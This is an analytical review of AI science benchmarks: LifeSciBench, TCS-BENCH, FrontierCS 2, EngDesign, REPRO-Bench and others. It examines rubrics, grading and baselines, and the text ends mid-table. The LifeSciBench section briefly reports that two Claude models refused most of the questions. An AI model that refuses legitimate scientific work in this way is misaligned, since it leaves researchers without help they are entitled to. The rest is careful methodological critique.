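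OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) reports that GPT-Rosalind passed 45.1 percent of the text-only tasks but 28.1 percent of those with files or links. The model passed 57.7 percent of translation tasks, but only 24.0 percent of tasks that required an exact sequence or structure and 14.8 percent of tasks that required a number. Partial credit helps explain the lower pass rates for exact answers, because a critique can omit several points and still pass, but an answer with a wrong number often fails. These results are almost the reverse of the usual assumption that models calculate well and judge badly, and a test made only of short calculations would not have shown this.

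The published rubrics are a reason to interpret a pass cautiously. One task asks whether an experiment in mice carrying human brain cells is enough evidence to support a drug for Alzheimer's disease. The rubric's answer is no, but that answer earns only 5 of the 72 points. A model that wrongly answered yes could still score 93 percent by listing every limitation in the rubric, while one that answered no for sound reasons that the rubric doesn't list would fail.

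Another task asks for the one or two most promising treatments for a cancer patient, yet its rubric awards points for discussing five drug targets. The published version shows nine points for the first target but only some of the points for the other four. If each target is worth nine points, the rubric totals 100, and an answer that discusses only two targets can get at most 73. A later section covers how reliably graders apply such rubrics.

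Liu and colleagues required at least 90 percent agreement among experts on each LifeSciBench task. This protects models from arbitrary marking but excludes questions that biologists are still arguing about. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude For Bioinformatics With BioMysteryBench* gives the example of metformin, a drug whose main target remains uncertain. Biologists routinely weigh the evidence for rival targets, but the rule would exclude such a question unless the experts agreed on how to assess that evidence. LifeSciBench also gives a model only one attempt, with no new results to react to, and has no published human score for comparison.

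It is hard to say how much newer models have improved. OpenAI gives GPT-6 Astra 60.3 percent without specifying whether this is an average score or a pass rate. It would be a small gain over GPT-Rosalind's results if it is an average score, but a very large one if it is a pass rate. OpenAI also calls the test "LifeSciBench Gold v1" in a footnote, so the tasks may have changed. In the same footnote, it says that Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 have no scores because they refuse most of the questions.

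### When a laboratory writes its own test

OpenAI made LifeSciBench, and an OpenAI model ranked first on it. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* states that the company designed the benchmark to measure and improve that model. This is a sensible way to develop a product, but a developer that works towards a test for months can improve its model's score more than the model's usefulness, even if no test questions leak into the training data.

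OpenAI also reported how GPT-Rosalind compared with GPT-5.5 on three of its other tests.

| OpenAI test | GPT-Rosalind | GPT-5.5 | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| LifeSciBench, tasks passed | 36.1% | 25.7% | 10.4 points |
| LifeSciBench, average score | 57.6% | 51.9% | 5.7 |
| LabWorkBench, on laboratory protocols | 63.2% | 55.8% | 7.4 |
| MedChemBench, on medicinal chemistry | 27.5% | 25.1% | 2.4 |
| GeneBench, on data analysis | 21.6% | 20.4% | 1.2 |

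The model's lead is largest in the LifeSciBench pass rate, as one would expect if OpenAI had tuned it to that test. But its lead in average LifeSciBench score is smaller than its lead on LabWorkBench, so much of the apparent advantage comes from answers that crossed the 70 percent passing threshold. The comparison is weak evidence of tuning, and because OpenAI ran all four tests, it can't rule out an advantage common to them all.

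The 453 scientists who reviewed the tasks had not written them, and at least 96 percent agreed that the tasks were realistic and useful. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score on 214 tasks, and its pass rate was only two points below GPT-5.5's, a gap too small to separate the two reliably. Any advantage the test gives OpenAI's general models is probably small.

Each model read the attached files through its own interface, so some of the differences between their scores may come from the software around the models. Experts re-marked a sample of answers to check the automated grading, but Liu and colleagues don't report how often the experts and the automated grader agreed. They also warn that licensing, privacy and biological safety may limit what they release, which would make it hard for outsiders to repeat the test. For GeneBench-Pro, OpenAI promised to give 50 questions to Artificial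 Analysis, an independent testing firm. Sharing LifeSciBench questions in the same way would be a better check than any further analysis of OpenAI's own scores.

### Tests built from published papers

Published research is easier to turn into questions, and it already includes data and conclusions. For *BABE*, experts wrote three questions about each source. The questions cover 12 subfields of biology, and many require the solver to combine a figure with its experimental context. In one, a molecular tool cuts RNA and leaves unusual chemical ends, and the solver must use diagrams to work out which of three enzymes can best rejoin them.

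GPT-5.1 scored highest with 52.3 percent, and Gemini 3 Pro came second with 52.0. Over eight attempts, GPT-5.1 averaged 55.1 percent, but it scored 76.0 percent when only the best attempt counted. The model can evidently find many correct answers, but not reliably. A biologist without the answer key couldn't always tell which attempt was best, so the average is the better guide to the model's usefulness.

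Zhou and colleagues also compare "strongly" and "weakly" correlated questions, but they define strong correlation in one place as each question depending on the answer to an earlier one, and in another as a question testing the source's central ideas. Gemini 3 Pro scored six points lower on the strongly correlated questions, but it isn't clear whether it had difficulty with chains of reasoning or with central ideas.

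*BioPhys-Bridge* (Xu, 2026) tests whether models can point to the evidence for their answers. Its 500 cases come from biophysics papers, and each links passages of evidence to a measured value, a physical model, a biological mechanism and a next decision. Experts annotated 81 cases, including all 50 in the test set, and GPT-4o helped structure all 500.

A model answers a question and cites the passages that support it. The main score, F1, combines precision P (the share of cited passages that are correct) with recall R (the share of correct passages that it cited):

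F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If two passages are correct and a model cites three, including one of those two, its precision is 1/3, its recall is 1/2, and its F1 is 0.4. DeepSeek v4 Flash scored highest, at 0.360, while a simple word-matching program scored 0.188. Choosing the next experiment was again the hardest task. The best model scored 0.216 on it, only slightly above the word-matching program's 0.173.

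Formatting failures badly distort this ranking. DeepSeek v4 Pro scored 0.111, but it gave no readable citations in 127 of 154 tasks. If those tasks all scored zero, it averaged about 0.63 on the other 27, far above the winner's overall score. Those 27 may have been easier, so v4 Pro isn't necessarily better at finding evidence, but its low score mostly reflects a failure to follow the output format. F1 also doesn't measure whether the answer is correct, and Xu reports no human score.

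Papers are also limited as a source because scientists tend to publish their clearest images. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine tasks meant to include the failed experiments and ambiguous images that papers leave out. OpenAI made the benchmark with Ligo, an enzyme design company, from real gels, bacterial colonies and instrument readings, according to DeepTech深科技's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026).

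### Which parts of biology are missing?

These tests cover molecular biology and medicine well, but ecology, evolution and field biology poorly. None of LifeSciBench's seven domains is devoted to any of these three fields. Its contributors needed at least two years in the biotechnology or pharmaceutical industry, which would rule out most ecologists. In BioPhys-Bridge, 314 of the 500 cases concern either how molecules bind to proteins or the dynamics of biological systems, and only two use models of evolutionary fitness. Good specialised tests of ecology may exist elsewhere, but a high score on these benchmarks is weak evidence that a model can reason about ecology.

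CURIE, a Google benchmark, includes tasks on biodiversity and proteins. Its 580 problems come from 429 research documents in six disciplines (Venugopalan, 2025, *Evaluating progress of LLMs on scientific problem-solving*). In the biodiversity task, a model must identify the region a map shows. The score is the area where the model's region and the correct one overlap, divided by the total area the two cover. In the protein task, the model must recover a protein's sequence from a file describing its structure, and the score is the proportion of the sequence that matches.

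All the models Google tested had substantial room for improvement, especially on tasks that required collecting many values from a paper, but those models are now old. The more lasting limit of the test is that locating a map is useful to an ecologist but doesn't involve explaining why a species lives in the area it shows.

Ecological questions would test reasoning as well as new facts, because field biologists often can't run the experiment that would tell two possible causes apart. Suppose frogs disappear from several ponds after a drought hits and a fungus arrives. Nobody can rerun the summer without the drought, so an ecologist might compare ponds that had the fungus but kept their water with ponds that dried out but had no fungus.

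The frogs may also still be there, unseen. If a surveyor has a 30 percent chance of seeing them on each visit to a pond where they live, the surveyor will miss them on all four of four independent visits 24 percent of the time (0.7⁴). A benchmark item could supply the survey records and ask which ponds to visit next, and its rubric could give credit for separating the two causes and for recognizing that surveyors may have missed frogs that were present.

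## What does testing computer science and engineering add?

Several science suites, including Google's CURIE, omit computer science even though many tests for it exist. In Venugopalan's list of CURIE's disciplines, the closest is quantum computing. Suites probably leave computer science out because most of its tests require working code. Nearly every science uses programming as a tool, so the makers of a science suite can reasonably treat it as they treat statistics. But computer scientists also work on questions that can't be settled by writing a working program.

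### Programming and computer science

*LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems for Code Generation* (2026), a review of research on code-writing agents, found that more studies used HumanEval than any other benchmark. HumanEval has 164 Python tasks. In each, the model writes a short function, and a program runs it on test inputs. A later version, HumanEval-X, sets the same tasks in Python, Java, C++, JavaScript and Go, but adds no new kind of reasoning.

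A programming question might ask for a function that sorts a list, while a computer scientist might ask how few comparisons any sorting method can use in the worst case. Five items can be arranged in 120 orders. Each comparison has two possible outcomes, so six comparisons can distinguish at most 2⁶ = 64 orders, and seven can distinguish at most 128. Any method that sorts five items by comparing pairs therefore needs at least seven comparisons in the worst case. Running programs can't establish this lower bound, because it also applies to programs that nobody has written yet.

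Other parts of the discipline are experimental. Researchers change one component of a database and measure whether the database answers queries faster, or they train a machine-learning model with and without a new feature and decide whether the difference in performance is more than noise.

*TCS-BENCH* (Paparas, van Wijland and colleagues, 2026) tests theoretical computer science with 300 statements from papers at three leading conferences. The model receives the definitions and earlier results that a proof needs, and must write the whole proof. Paparas and colleagues also mapped which statements in each paper depend on which others, so they can make a task harder by deleting an intermediate result, which the model must then discover and prove.

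GPT-5.6 Pro proved 68 percent of the statements, Gemini 3.1 Deep Think 52 percent and Claude Opus 5 33 percent. Most of the benchmark's makers work at Google, whose in-house system scored 71 percent. A language model grades each proof by comparing it with the published one four times, and the proof passes if at least three of the four verdicts are favourable. The grader's verdicts matched experts' on more than 90 of 100 proofs. That figure may be too high, because Paparas and colleagues call those proofs "held-out" but seem to have used them to tune the grader's instructions. If the grader wrongly accepts 10 percent of bad proofs and wrongly rejects 10 percent of good ones, a model that truly succeeds at rate p will appear to score 0.1 + 0.8p. GPT-5.6 Pro's true rate would then be about 73 percent and Opus 5's about 29 percent, so errors of this size wouldn't change their order.

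Proving a theorem about an algorithm is easier when the algorithm is given. In one example from *TCS-BENCH*, the task is to prove that a given algorithm, "Algorithm 2", finishes in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), which has 398 challenges, withholds the algorithm when designing it is part of the task. It rewrites the theorem to claim only that a suitable algorithm exists, so the solver has to construct one.

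Researchers also have to decide what to prove. *FormalTCS* (2026) has models propose core claims of their own and reports that they can prove them rigorously. This is encouraging, though a model that chooses its own claims can choose ones it is able to prove.

### Improving on published systems

In *FrontierCS 2*, Mang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested the experimental side with 48 tasks in 13 domains, including databases, security, robotics and machine-learning systems. For nearly every task, they took the code that accompanied a research paper, deleted the part that implemented the paper's main idea, and asked an agent to write something better. The agent has five hours and can submit changes for scoring any number of times. At the end it picks one version, which a separate program tests on data the agent has never seen.

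The agent's code is judged against the deleted code, and it passes only if it meets the threshold on every measure in every test case. In one video-generation task, the agent's code must take at least 4 percent less time than the original while keeping picture quality within narrow limits, so a model that reproduced the original from memory would fail.

Claude Opus 5.5 passed 58 percent of the tasks, and each of the other 11 agents passed fewer than half. Sixteen of the tasks were not passed by any agent. With 48 tasks and one attempt at each, the margin of error on the top score is about 14 points.

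One task was to redesign a circuit that decides which data packet a network switch sends next. The original circuit loses time because it reads a counter from memory and only then checks whether a recent operation has changed it. Gemini 4 Argon kept the counters in memory but did most of the checking during the read. Claude Opus 5.5 moved the counters into registers, which are faster to reach. Both designs passed, but a grader using an answer key that described only one of them would have rejected the other.

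Automatic scoring can also miss the most interesting answer. Another task concerned a system that lets someone look up a database entry without revealing which one. Muse Wonder 1.0 applied a method that lets disk arrays recover from two failed disks, and cut the size of each lookup far more than any other passing agent did. GPT-6.1 Sol scored slightly higher but reduced lookup size much less. Mang and colleagues noticed Muse Wonder's idea only when they read the code.

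### A science test that includes computer science

*Sci-MMR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests computer science alongside physics, biology and chemistry. Computer science accounts for 63 of the 235 questions (27 percent), second only to physics, and engineering has none. Each question comes from a research paper and requires the model to combine evidence from several figures, with an average of nine panels, to reach a scientific conclusion.

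Sci-MMR covers computer science narrowly. Machine learning, language models and AI agents account for 47 of the 63 questions, and the listed domains don't include algorithms, databases, networks or operating systems. Models that did well on these questions showed that they could interpret AI experiments, which is useful but only part of computer science.

Including computer science hardly changed the ranking of the eight models. GPT-5.5 came first with 67.7 percent overall and 73.0 percent in computer science. If the totals are recalculated without computer science, using the published scores for each discipline, only Kimi K2.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro swap places, and they were one question apart on the full test.

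One reason may be that the task is the same kind in all four disciplines. Average accuracy rose from 46 to 74 percent when the researchers supplied written descriptions of the evidence in the figures, so much of the difficulty lay in extracting that evidence from the figures, whatever the subject.

### From calculation to design

General tests have many engineering questions, but most require a calculation or a fact. A typical question might require calculating the stress in a steel beam from its dimensions, while a design question requires choosing a beam that keeps the stress within a given limit.

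Suppose a steel beam sticks out 2 metres from a wall and carries 1 kilonewton at its tip, roughly the weight of a 100-kilogram person. The stress must stay below 150 megapascals (MPa). The bending moment is greatest at the wall, where it is 1,000 N × 2,000 mm = 2,000,000 N·mm. Stress equals this moment divided by the section modulus, which measures how well the cross-section's shape resists bending. The section modulus must therefore be at least 2,000,000 ÷ 150 = 13,333 mm³.

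For a solid rectangle of width b and height h, the section modulus is bh²/6, and many combinations are large enough. The tip also sinks under the load by

FL³ / (3EI), where I = bh³ / 12.

F is the load, L is the length and E is the stiffness modulus of steel, about 200 gigapascals. The table compares two designs.

| Width × height | Section modulus | Stress | Deflection at the tip | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
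| 20 × 64 mm | 13,653 mm³ | 146.5 MPa | 30.5 mm | 20 kg |
| 40 × 45 mm | 13,500 mm³ | 148.1 MPa | 43.9 mm | 28 kg |

Both designs meet the stress limit, but only the first passes if the tip may sink no more than 35 mm. The first is also 8 kg lighter.

A program can mark this question without an answer key. It reads the width and height, computes the stress and deflection, and rejects any design that exceeds either limit. It would accept a 25 × 58 mm beam even if the question's author had never thought of one. It could also give more credit to lighter acceptable designs.

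A program that rewards low weight also needs to check for buckling. Without that check, a 5 × 127 mm beam would beat every design above, because it meets both limits and weighs only 10 kg, but it would twist and buckle sideways at about a third of the load. The program's author has to think of adding the check, and models may not be much help yet. *FEM-Bench* (2025), a test of writing structural analysis code, found that models had persistent weaknesses in buckling problems and in writing tests that catch faulty code.

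### Running a simulation

Simple formulas work for a rectangular beam but not for most real products, so engineers often use finite element analysis. This method divides an object into small pieces, approximates the physical equations on each piece, and solves them all together.

*FEABench* (Mudur, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can operate simulation software. The main set has 15 problems, each with a single numerical answer that the marking program can check. Another 200 tasks come from software tutorials and have no such answer. The problem statement gives the shape, materials and physical conditions, and the model writes commands to build the simulation. This is harder than a textbook calculation, but it isn't design, because the problem already specifies what to build.

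In the best agent's solutions, 88 percent of the commands ran, but only one of its 15 answers came within the permitted 10 percent of the correct value. Commands that run are evidently weak evidence that the physics is right. Even the one accepted answer was an accident, because the agent returned the software's default temperature of 20°C and the correct value happened to be 18.3°C.

Shi and Zhang (2026), in *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?*, repeated the test with newer models. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 each solved five of the 15 problems. In their table, the original FEABench agent also solved five, which would mean no progress, but Mudur and colleagues report only the accidental match. *MarkovSim* (2026) describes a later agent that passed two FEABench problems on all three attempts. Its error was about 0.03 percent on one and 7 to 8 percent on the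 other. The second error was so consistent that it probably came from a modelling choice rather than chance, but both answers count as equally correct under a 10 percent tolerance.

Many other simulation benchmarks don't check the numbers. Of the suites on which Shi and Zhang report results, only FEABench and FoamBench, a test of fluid simulation, compare a simulation's output with a numerical reference. The rest accept a simulation if it runs to completion or a model judge approves it. On FoamBench, the success rate based on a model judge's assessment of whether simulations had run sometimes differed by about 20 percentage points from the rate under the strict numerical check.

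Missing knowledge caused some of the failures on FoamBench. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 81 percent of the 110 cases without tutorials and 96 percent when it had to read a relevant one first. Engineers can normally consult documentation, so a test without it may understate how useful the model would be at work.

### Tests of engineering design

*Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced EngDesign, which has 101 tasks in nine domains, including structures, robotics, control systems and computer hardware. The average task description is more than ten times as long as an engineering question in *SuperGPQA*, because it has to state goals and constraints. For most tasks, a program simulates or tests the proposed design and gives partial credit for the requirements the design meets. Each task also has a reference design that meets every requirement, which shows that the task is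 possible but doesn't serve as an answer key.

OpenAI's o3 had the highest pass rate, 34 percent. Every model failed every attempt at designing analogue circuits. On a subset of 71 tasks, o3 reached nearly 60 percent after ten rounds in which it saw its results and tried again. Engineers also revise their designs after testing them, so the higher figure may better reflect how people would use a model. But the feedback came from the program that marked the tasks, and engineers wouldn't normally have such a program for a new product.

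People also read the failed designs and recorded the causes of failure. The table gives each cause as a share of all recorded causes.

| Cause of failure | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Broke a stated constraint | 31.9% | 36.0% |
| Lacked engineering knowledge | 31.9% | 30.7% |
| Reused a familiar solution that didn't fit | 15.9% | 10.5% |
| Invented equations, values or designs | 12.4% | 13.2% |
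| Calculated wrongly | 6.2% | 7.0% |
| Other | 1.7% | 2.6% |

These models are old, but their failures show what a design test adds. Only about one in fifteen recorded causes was a calculation error, so a test made up of calculations would have missed most of the reasons these designs failed.

*PhysDesignBench* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models on 26 tasks, mostly designing devices that guide or filter light on a chip. Sixteen are open design problems. In the other ten, the agent reads a paper about a device and tries to match the device's performance. The marking program checks that a design is valid, for instance that its parts connect and obey manufacturing rules. To pass, a valid design must also come within 5 percent of every performance target.

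| Agent | Valid open designs, out of 16 | Open designs that passed | All tasks passed, out of 26 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 16 | 2 | 5 | 0.474 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 15 | 2 | 5 | 0.397 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 14 | 2 | 5 | 0.395 |

The average score measures how good a design is, even if it misses a target. For each task, the program computes a quantity J that the agent should minimize, then converts it to a score of 1 / (1 + J/c), where c is a fixed reference value. A design with J equal to c scores 0.5, and one with J equal to half of c scores 0.67. Invalid designs score zero.

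GPT-6 Astra clearly leads on this measure, although the three agents tie on tasks passed. Claude Opus 5.5, which leads on *FrontierCS 2*, comes second. Most agents attempted each task only once, so small differences between them mean little.

The best agents could therefore produce a valid design almost every time, but rarely one that performed well enough. Part of the gap may come from demanding targets. For the open problems, experts confirmed only that a valid design existed, not that one could meet every target.

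The records of the agents' work show more specific failures. Gemini 4 Argon calibrated heaters as if each worked in isolation, although heat from 30 zones affected the device. GLM 5.3 Flash found a sign error and calculated a correction, then carried on with the uncorrected version. Doubling its time limit to four hours and allowing more simulation runs raised its valid designs only from three to six, out of 16.

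Newer tests vary what the agent has to decide. *EngiWorld* (2026) lets agents choose their own engineering software, and *Frontier-Eng* (2026) scores the best workable design an agent finds within a fixed budget. *SimuVerity* (2026) tests each of its 101 system models in several simulated scenarios, which should catch a system model that behaves correctly only under one set of conditions. *Can It Actually Work?* (2026) covers 46 families of mechanism and doesn't prescribe their mechanical form. Its results suggest that skill at modelling 3D shapes doesn't always carry over to building working mechanisms.

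### What simulation cannot check

A simulation checks a design only against the physics and requirements that somebody put into it. The formulas for the 20 × 64 mm beam included the load at the tip but not the beam's own weight. Adding the weight raises the stress from 146.5 to about 161 MPa, which is above the limit. A beam 67 mm high would pass.

Manufacturing variation can also make a design fail. The original beam would exceed the stress limit if it were made 1 mm too shallow, even ignoring its own weight. A program can test for such variation, and some tasks in PhysDesignBench simulate up to 12 combinations of manufacturing conditions. Momeni and colleagues still warn that a design that passes may be hard to make or may behave differently in a physical experiment. Building the design is a stronger check, but it takes time and money, so benchmark makers use simulations instead.

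Cost is easy to calculate if the benchmark includes prices, but prices depend on the supplier and the number of units. If a supplier stocks 65 mm bar, using it as is will cost less than machining it down to 64 mm, even though the program would rank the lighter beam higher.

The right safety margin depends on circumstances. Ordinary structural steel starts to deform permanently at around 250 MPa, so a limit of 150 MPa leaves some room for error. But if one person leaning on a beam brings it to that limit, a second person would raise the stress to about 300 MPa and bend the beam permanently. A program can enforce the 150 MPa limit, but whether that limit is strict enough depends on who will use the beam and what happens if it fails.

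The requirements may also be wrong. An engineer might ask why the beam has to stick out unsupported, since a diagonal brace underneath would allow much thinner steel. The brace could be the best answer to the client's problem, but a program that reads only a width and a height can't accept it. A person or a model judge would have to grade such a suggestion.

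## What can be tested in the social sciences?

The program that grades a beam design uses formulas, and social scientists have few formulas that dependable. Many of their questions still have checkable answers, but those answers come from other sources.

| Source of the answer | Example of a question | What a good score may really reflect |
|---|---|---|
| An expert's label on a text | Is this message to a politician abusive or only critical? | Agreement with one researcher |
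| The result of a real study | How much will this message change people's opinions? | Having read the result |
| A rerun of a study's data and code | Do the published numbers come out again? | Guessing the most common verdict |
| An exam key or a teacher's solution | Should a hospital promote an excellent doctor who works badly with colleagues? | Covering the points on a checklist |

### Labels on texts

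Political scientists and sociologists often have to sort thousands of texts before they can count anything. The 27 datasets in BenCSSmark come from research projects that did this with French texts, including newspaper articles going back to 1945, radio opinion pieces, tweets and party manifestos. In most of the datasets, a model reads a sentence, a paragraph or a whole article and picks a category. The largest has 28,215 sentences from manifestos, and the model must find the ones that pledge a reform. In another, the model must decide whether a radio commentator is making a political forecast.

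Three datasets, of 2,152, 651 and 1,174 tweets, distinguish abusive, critical and supportive messages to politicians. To see why the distinction matters, suppose politicians receive 1,000 messages, of which 50 are abusive and 300 are critical. A model finds all 50 abusive messages but also mistakes 30 of the critical ones for abuse. It labels about 97 percent of the messages correctly, which would look excellent on a leaderboard, but a researcher who used it would report 80 abusive messages instead of 50.

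Chatelain and colleagues keep every annotator's label where they can, so that users can see which texts people disagreed about. So far they can do this for only five of the 27 datasets. Fourteen were labeled by a single person, usually an expert, so disagreement can't be measured. A high score on those datasets means that a model agrees with one researcher. That agreement is what the researcher needs from an assistant, but it is weaker evidence that the model understands "social class" or "bias" as the rest of the discipline does.

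The collection isn't open to outsiders yet, because some of the texts belong to newspapers and others may identify individuals. Chatelain and colleagues also note that nobody knows how models perform on its more unusual tasks. For now, the collection mainly shows that social scientists already have plenty of material for a benchmark.

### Forecasting the results of experiments

In a simple survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people to two groups, show each group a different message, and then ask everyone the same question. The difference between the groups' average answers is the treatment effect. To forecast it, researchers can describe an imaginary respondent to a language model, add one of the messages, and ask how that person would answer. They repeat this for many imaginary respondents and both messages, then compare the average answers.

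In the 2024 working paper *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 predict 476 effects from 70 US survey experiments. Its predictions correlated with the real effects at 0.85, at least as well as human forecasters' predictions did. The later version in *Nature*, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026), covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The correlation stayed high for studies that were not public before GPT-4's training data ended, so memory of the results can't be the main reason for its accuracy.

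GPT-4 was much worse at predicting the size of effects. Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, points out in a commentary that its estimates were around twice as big as the real effects. A correlation hides this completely. If the true effect is τ and the forecast is always 2τ, the correlation is perfect, but the squared error is

(2τ − τ)² = τ²,

which is exactly the error of someone who predicts that nothing ever has any effect. Halving every forecast would solve the problem, as long as the exaggeration stays the same in new studies. A researcher choosing between two messages could use the uncorrected forecasts anyway, since only their order matters. A government deciding whether a campaign is worth its cost could not.

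Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, scored models' numerical forecasts of effect sizes. She gave the models the plans that economists register before an experiment, but no web access. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers. She measured effects in standard deviations (SD) of the outcome, so that effects on income can be compared with effects on exam marks. The table covers the 862 questions from 21 papers released since May 2026, after the training cutoff of the newest model.

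| Forecast | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0213 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0226 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0299 |
| The average effect in the other papers | 0.0348 |
| No effect, every time | 0.0400 |

The last row also shows how large the effects were, because the error of a zero forecast is the effect itself. The square root of the zero forecast's squared error is 0.20 SD, and Astra's is 0.146 SD. Astra's forecasts reduced the squared error by a little under half compared with forecasting zero. Some of the remaining error came from chance variation in the experiments, which no forecaster could predict. On the questions where Vivalt could subtract this noise, the reduction was 62 percent.

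The test separates models from simple guesses better than it separates the best models from each other. Its 862 questions come from 21 papers, and questions from the same paper tend to be easy or hard together. The test therefore provides much less information than 862 independent questions would, and a few papers account for much of the error.

Vivalt took more care than usual to ensure that the models had not seen the answers. She excluded papers whose findings had appeared anywhere before the relevant cutoff, and asked the models to report any results they remembered. The models reported none for the papers she kept but recognised some of the excluded ones, which suggests that the check works. A registered plan can still contain hints, such as results from a pilot study or the researchers' own hypothesis, so part of a model's accuracy may come from the economists' well-informed expectations.

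The selection of questions is another limit. Models wrote 14,103 questions from the plans, but only about a tenth reached the main sample, mostly because the rest had no clear match in the published results. A good score is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would do on outcomes that economists planned to measure but didn't report.

### Where forecasts are weaker

Models predict the results of some kinds of experiment much less accurately than others. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reported 78 percent accuracy on 276 field experiments from well-known economics papers, but the method had trouble with experiments involving ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. Models could have read about many of the 276 experiments, so 78 percent may overstate how well they predict new ones.

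Language models have more trouble reproducing interactions than main effects. A main effect might be that a message raises support for a tax, and an interaction might be that it does so among tenants but not among homeowners. According to *The AI interviewer*, which reviews earlier work, Cui and colleagues reran 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 and reproduced 76 percent of the main effects but only 47 percent of the interactions. Much of sociology studies differences between groups, so this weakness matters more there than the average suggests.

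Discussion between people adds another complication. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o play groups of advisers debating foreign-policy decisions. The simulated treatment effects pointed in the same direction as the human ones in five of six comparisons. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since coin tosses would get at least five right about 11 percent of the time. The human results had also been public since 2022, so GPT-4o may have seen them in training. Even if it had not, it could know how people usually respond to one of the tasks, which frames an epidemic in terms of lives saved or lives lost and is among the most famous experiments in psychology.

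A model can predict an average effect well and still describe the population badly. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), a Pew Research Center report, found that simulated respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some opinions look nearly universal. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) therefore gives separate scores for treatment effects, the spread of answers and predictions for individuals. It also measures whether adding simulated answers to data from real people makes an estimate more precise. Its two trials, on COVID-19 vaccination in Ghana and Sweden, measure what people did, whereas most earlier evidence comes from online experiments in which people read a text and reported an attitude.

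### Checking published findings

Besides forecasting what a study will find, models can be given a reproduction test, in which they check whether the published numbers follow from the study's own data and code. *REPRO-Bench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses 112 social science papers that experts had already tried to reproduce. For each one, an agent receives the paper, a list of its main findings, and a package of data and code that averages 142 files. The agent must then score the paper's reproducibility from 1 to 4.

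| Score | Meaning | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The main findings can't be reproduced | 20 |
| 2 | Minor inconsistencies or errors in the code | 36 |
| 3 | Minor reporting problems, such as rounding | 8 |
| 4 | Fully reproducible | 48 |

These distinctions require close reading. In one paper, the code gave white people and people classed as "other" the same value for race, and correcting this changed the main findings significantly. In another, someone had rounded 3.848 to 3.85 and then to 3.9.

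The best existing agent gave the right score for 21.4 percent of the papers, below the 25 percent expected from random guessing. Hu and colleagues then built REPRO-Agent, which reached 36.6 percent, a relative improvement of 71 percent. However, an agent that always answered "4" would have scored 43 percent. Random guessing is a poor baseline when some answers are much more common than others. Exact scoring also treats a 3 as no better than a 1 when the right answer is 4. Grouping scores 1 with 2 and 3 with 4 would put 56 papers in each group, so always giving the same answer would score 50 percent.

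REPRO-Bench grades only the final score. *PaperRepro* (2026), which describes a newer system tested on the same papers, also records whether a system ran the package and got usable output. This helps distinguish a real check from a guess. A model could still answer from memory, because every paper in the benchmark has a public reproduction report that the model may have read.

Those first agents are now old, and economists have begun to use models for this work on a much larger scale. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, ran a model on 4,452 replication packages from five economics journals. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices, or 78 percent. A discrepancy can be as trivial as the rounding example, so this doesn't mean that 78 percent of the articles are wrong. The workflow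 also sped up a calculation more than tenfold in 496 articles, with similar or better accuracy. These results are good evidence that models can be useful here, but to turn them into a benchmark, people would have to establish which flags were right and which problems the model missed.

### Exam questions with pictures

*HSSBench* (Kang, Gong and colleagues, 2025) has 13,152 multiple-choice questions about images in geography, economics, culture, art, history and the social sciences. It is available in the six official languages of the United Nations. Experts in these fields averaged 93.8 percent, and random guessing gives 24.6 percent. The best model tested got 54.2 percent in English when answering without writing out its reasoning.

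Kang and colleagues also made open-ended versions of the questions that still made sense without answer options. The table gives GPT-4.1's scores on both versions when it reasoned before answering.

| Field | Multiple choice | Open answer |
|---|---|---|
| Economics | 48.1% | 52.7% |
| Social sciences | 35.4% | 49.3% |
| History | 41.9% | 48.8% |
| Geography | 39.8% | 40.4% |
| Culture | 49.0% | 24.9% |
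| Art | 43.5% | 23.5% |

The social sciences were GPT-4.1's worst field when the questions were multiple choice and its second best when the options were removed. It is odd that removing the options helped at all. The most likely reason is that the open version contains only some of the questions, and perhaps the easier ones in some fields. Whatever the reason, these scores are a poor guide to which fields the model was good at.

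Low scores on HSSBench are also weak evidence of poor reasoning about society. When experts replaced the images with careful written descriptions, accuracy rose noticeably, so part of the difficulty was seeing what mattered in the picture. One example in the paper depends on recognising a style of business handwriting, which is a fair test of cultural knowledge but rather different from a sociologist's work.

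Kang and colleagues argue that questions in the humanities and social sciences often have several valid interpretations, yet their own question format allows only one correct option. Where a source question had several right answers, they merged these into a single choice. This works when the answers belong to one list, such as the causes of inflation, but less well when they are rival explanations.

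### Business cases

Business schools teach with cases, which describe a decision at a real or fictional organisation. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) introduces BusinessCaseBench, which has 615 questions in 18 disciplines, based on 238 cases. In an economics question, the model studies voting data from a city's budget programme and recommends a voting rule. In an ethics question, it considers a data scientist whose employer wants software to estimate which job applicants may become pregnant.

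A model judge checks each answer, point by point, against a rubric taken from the instructor's solution. The rubrics average about 14 points per question. Patel and colleagues report the average share of points earned and the share of answers that earned every point.

| Model | Average points earned | Complete answers |
|---|---|---|
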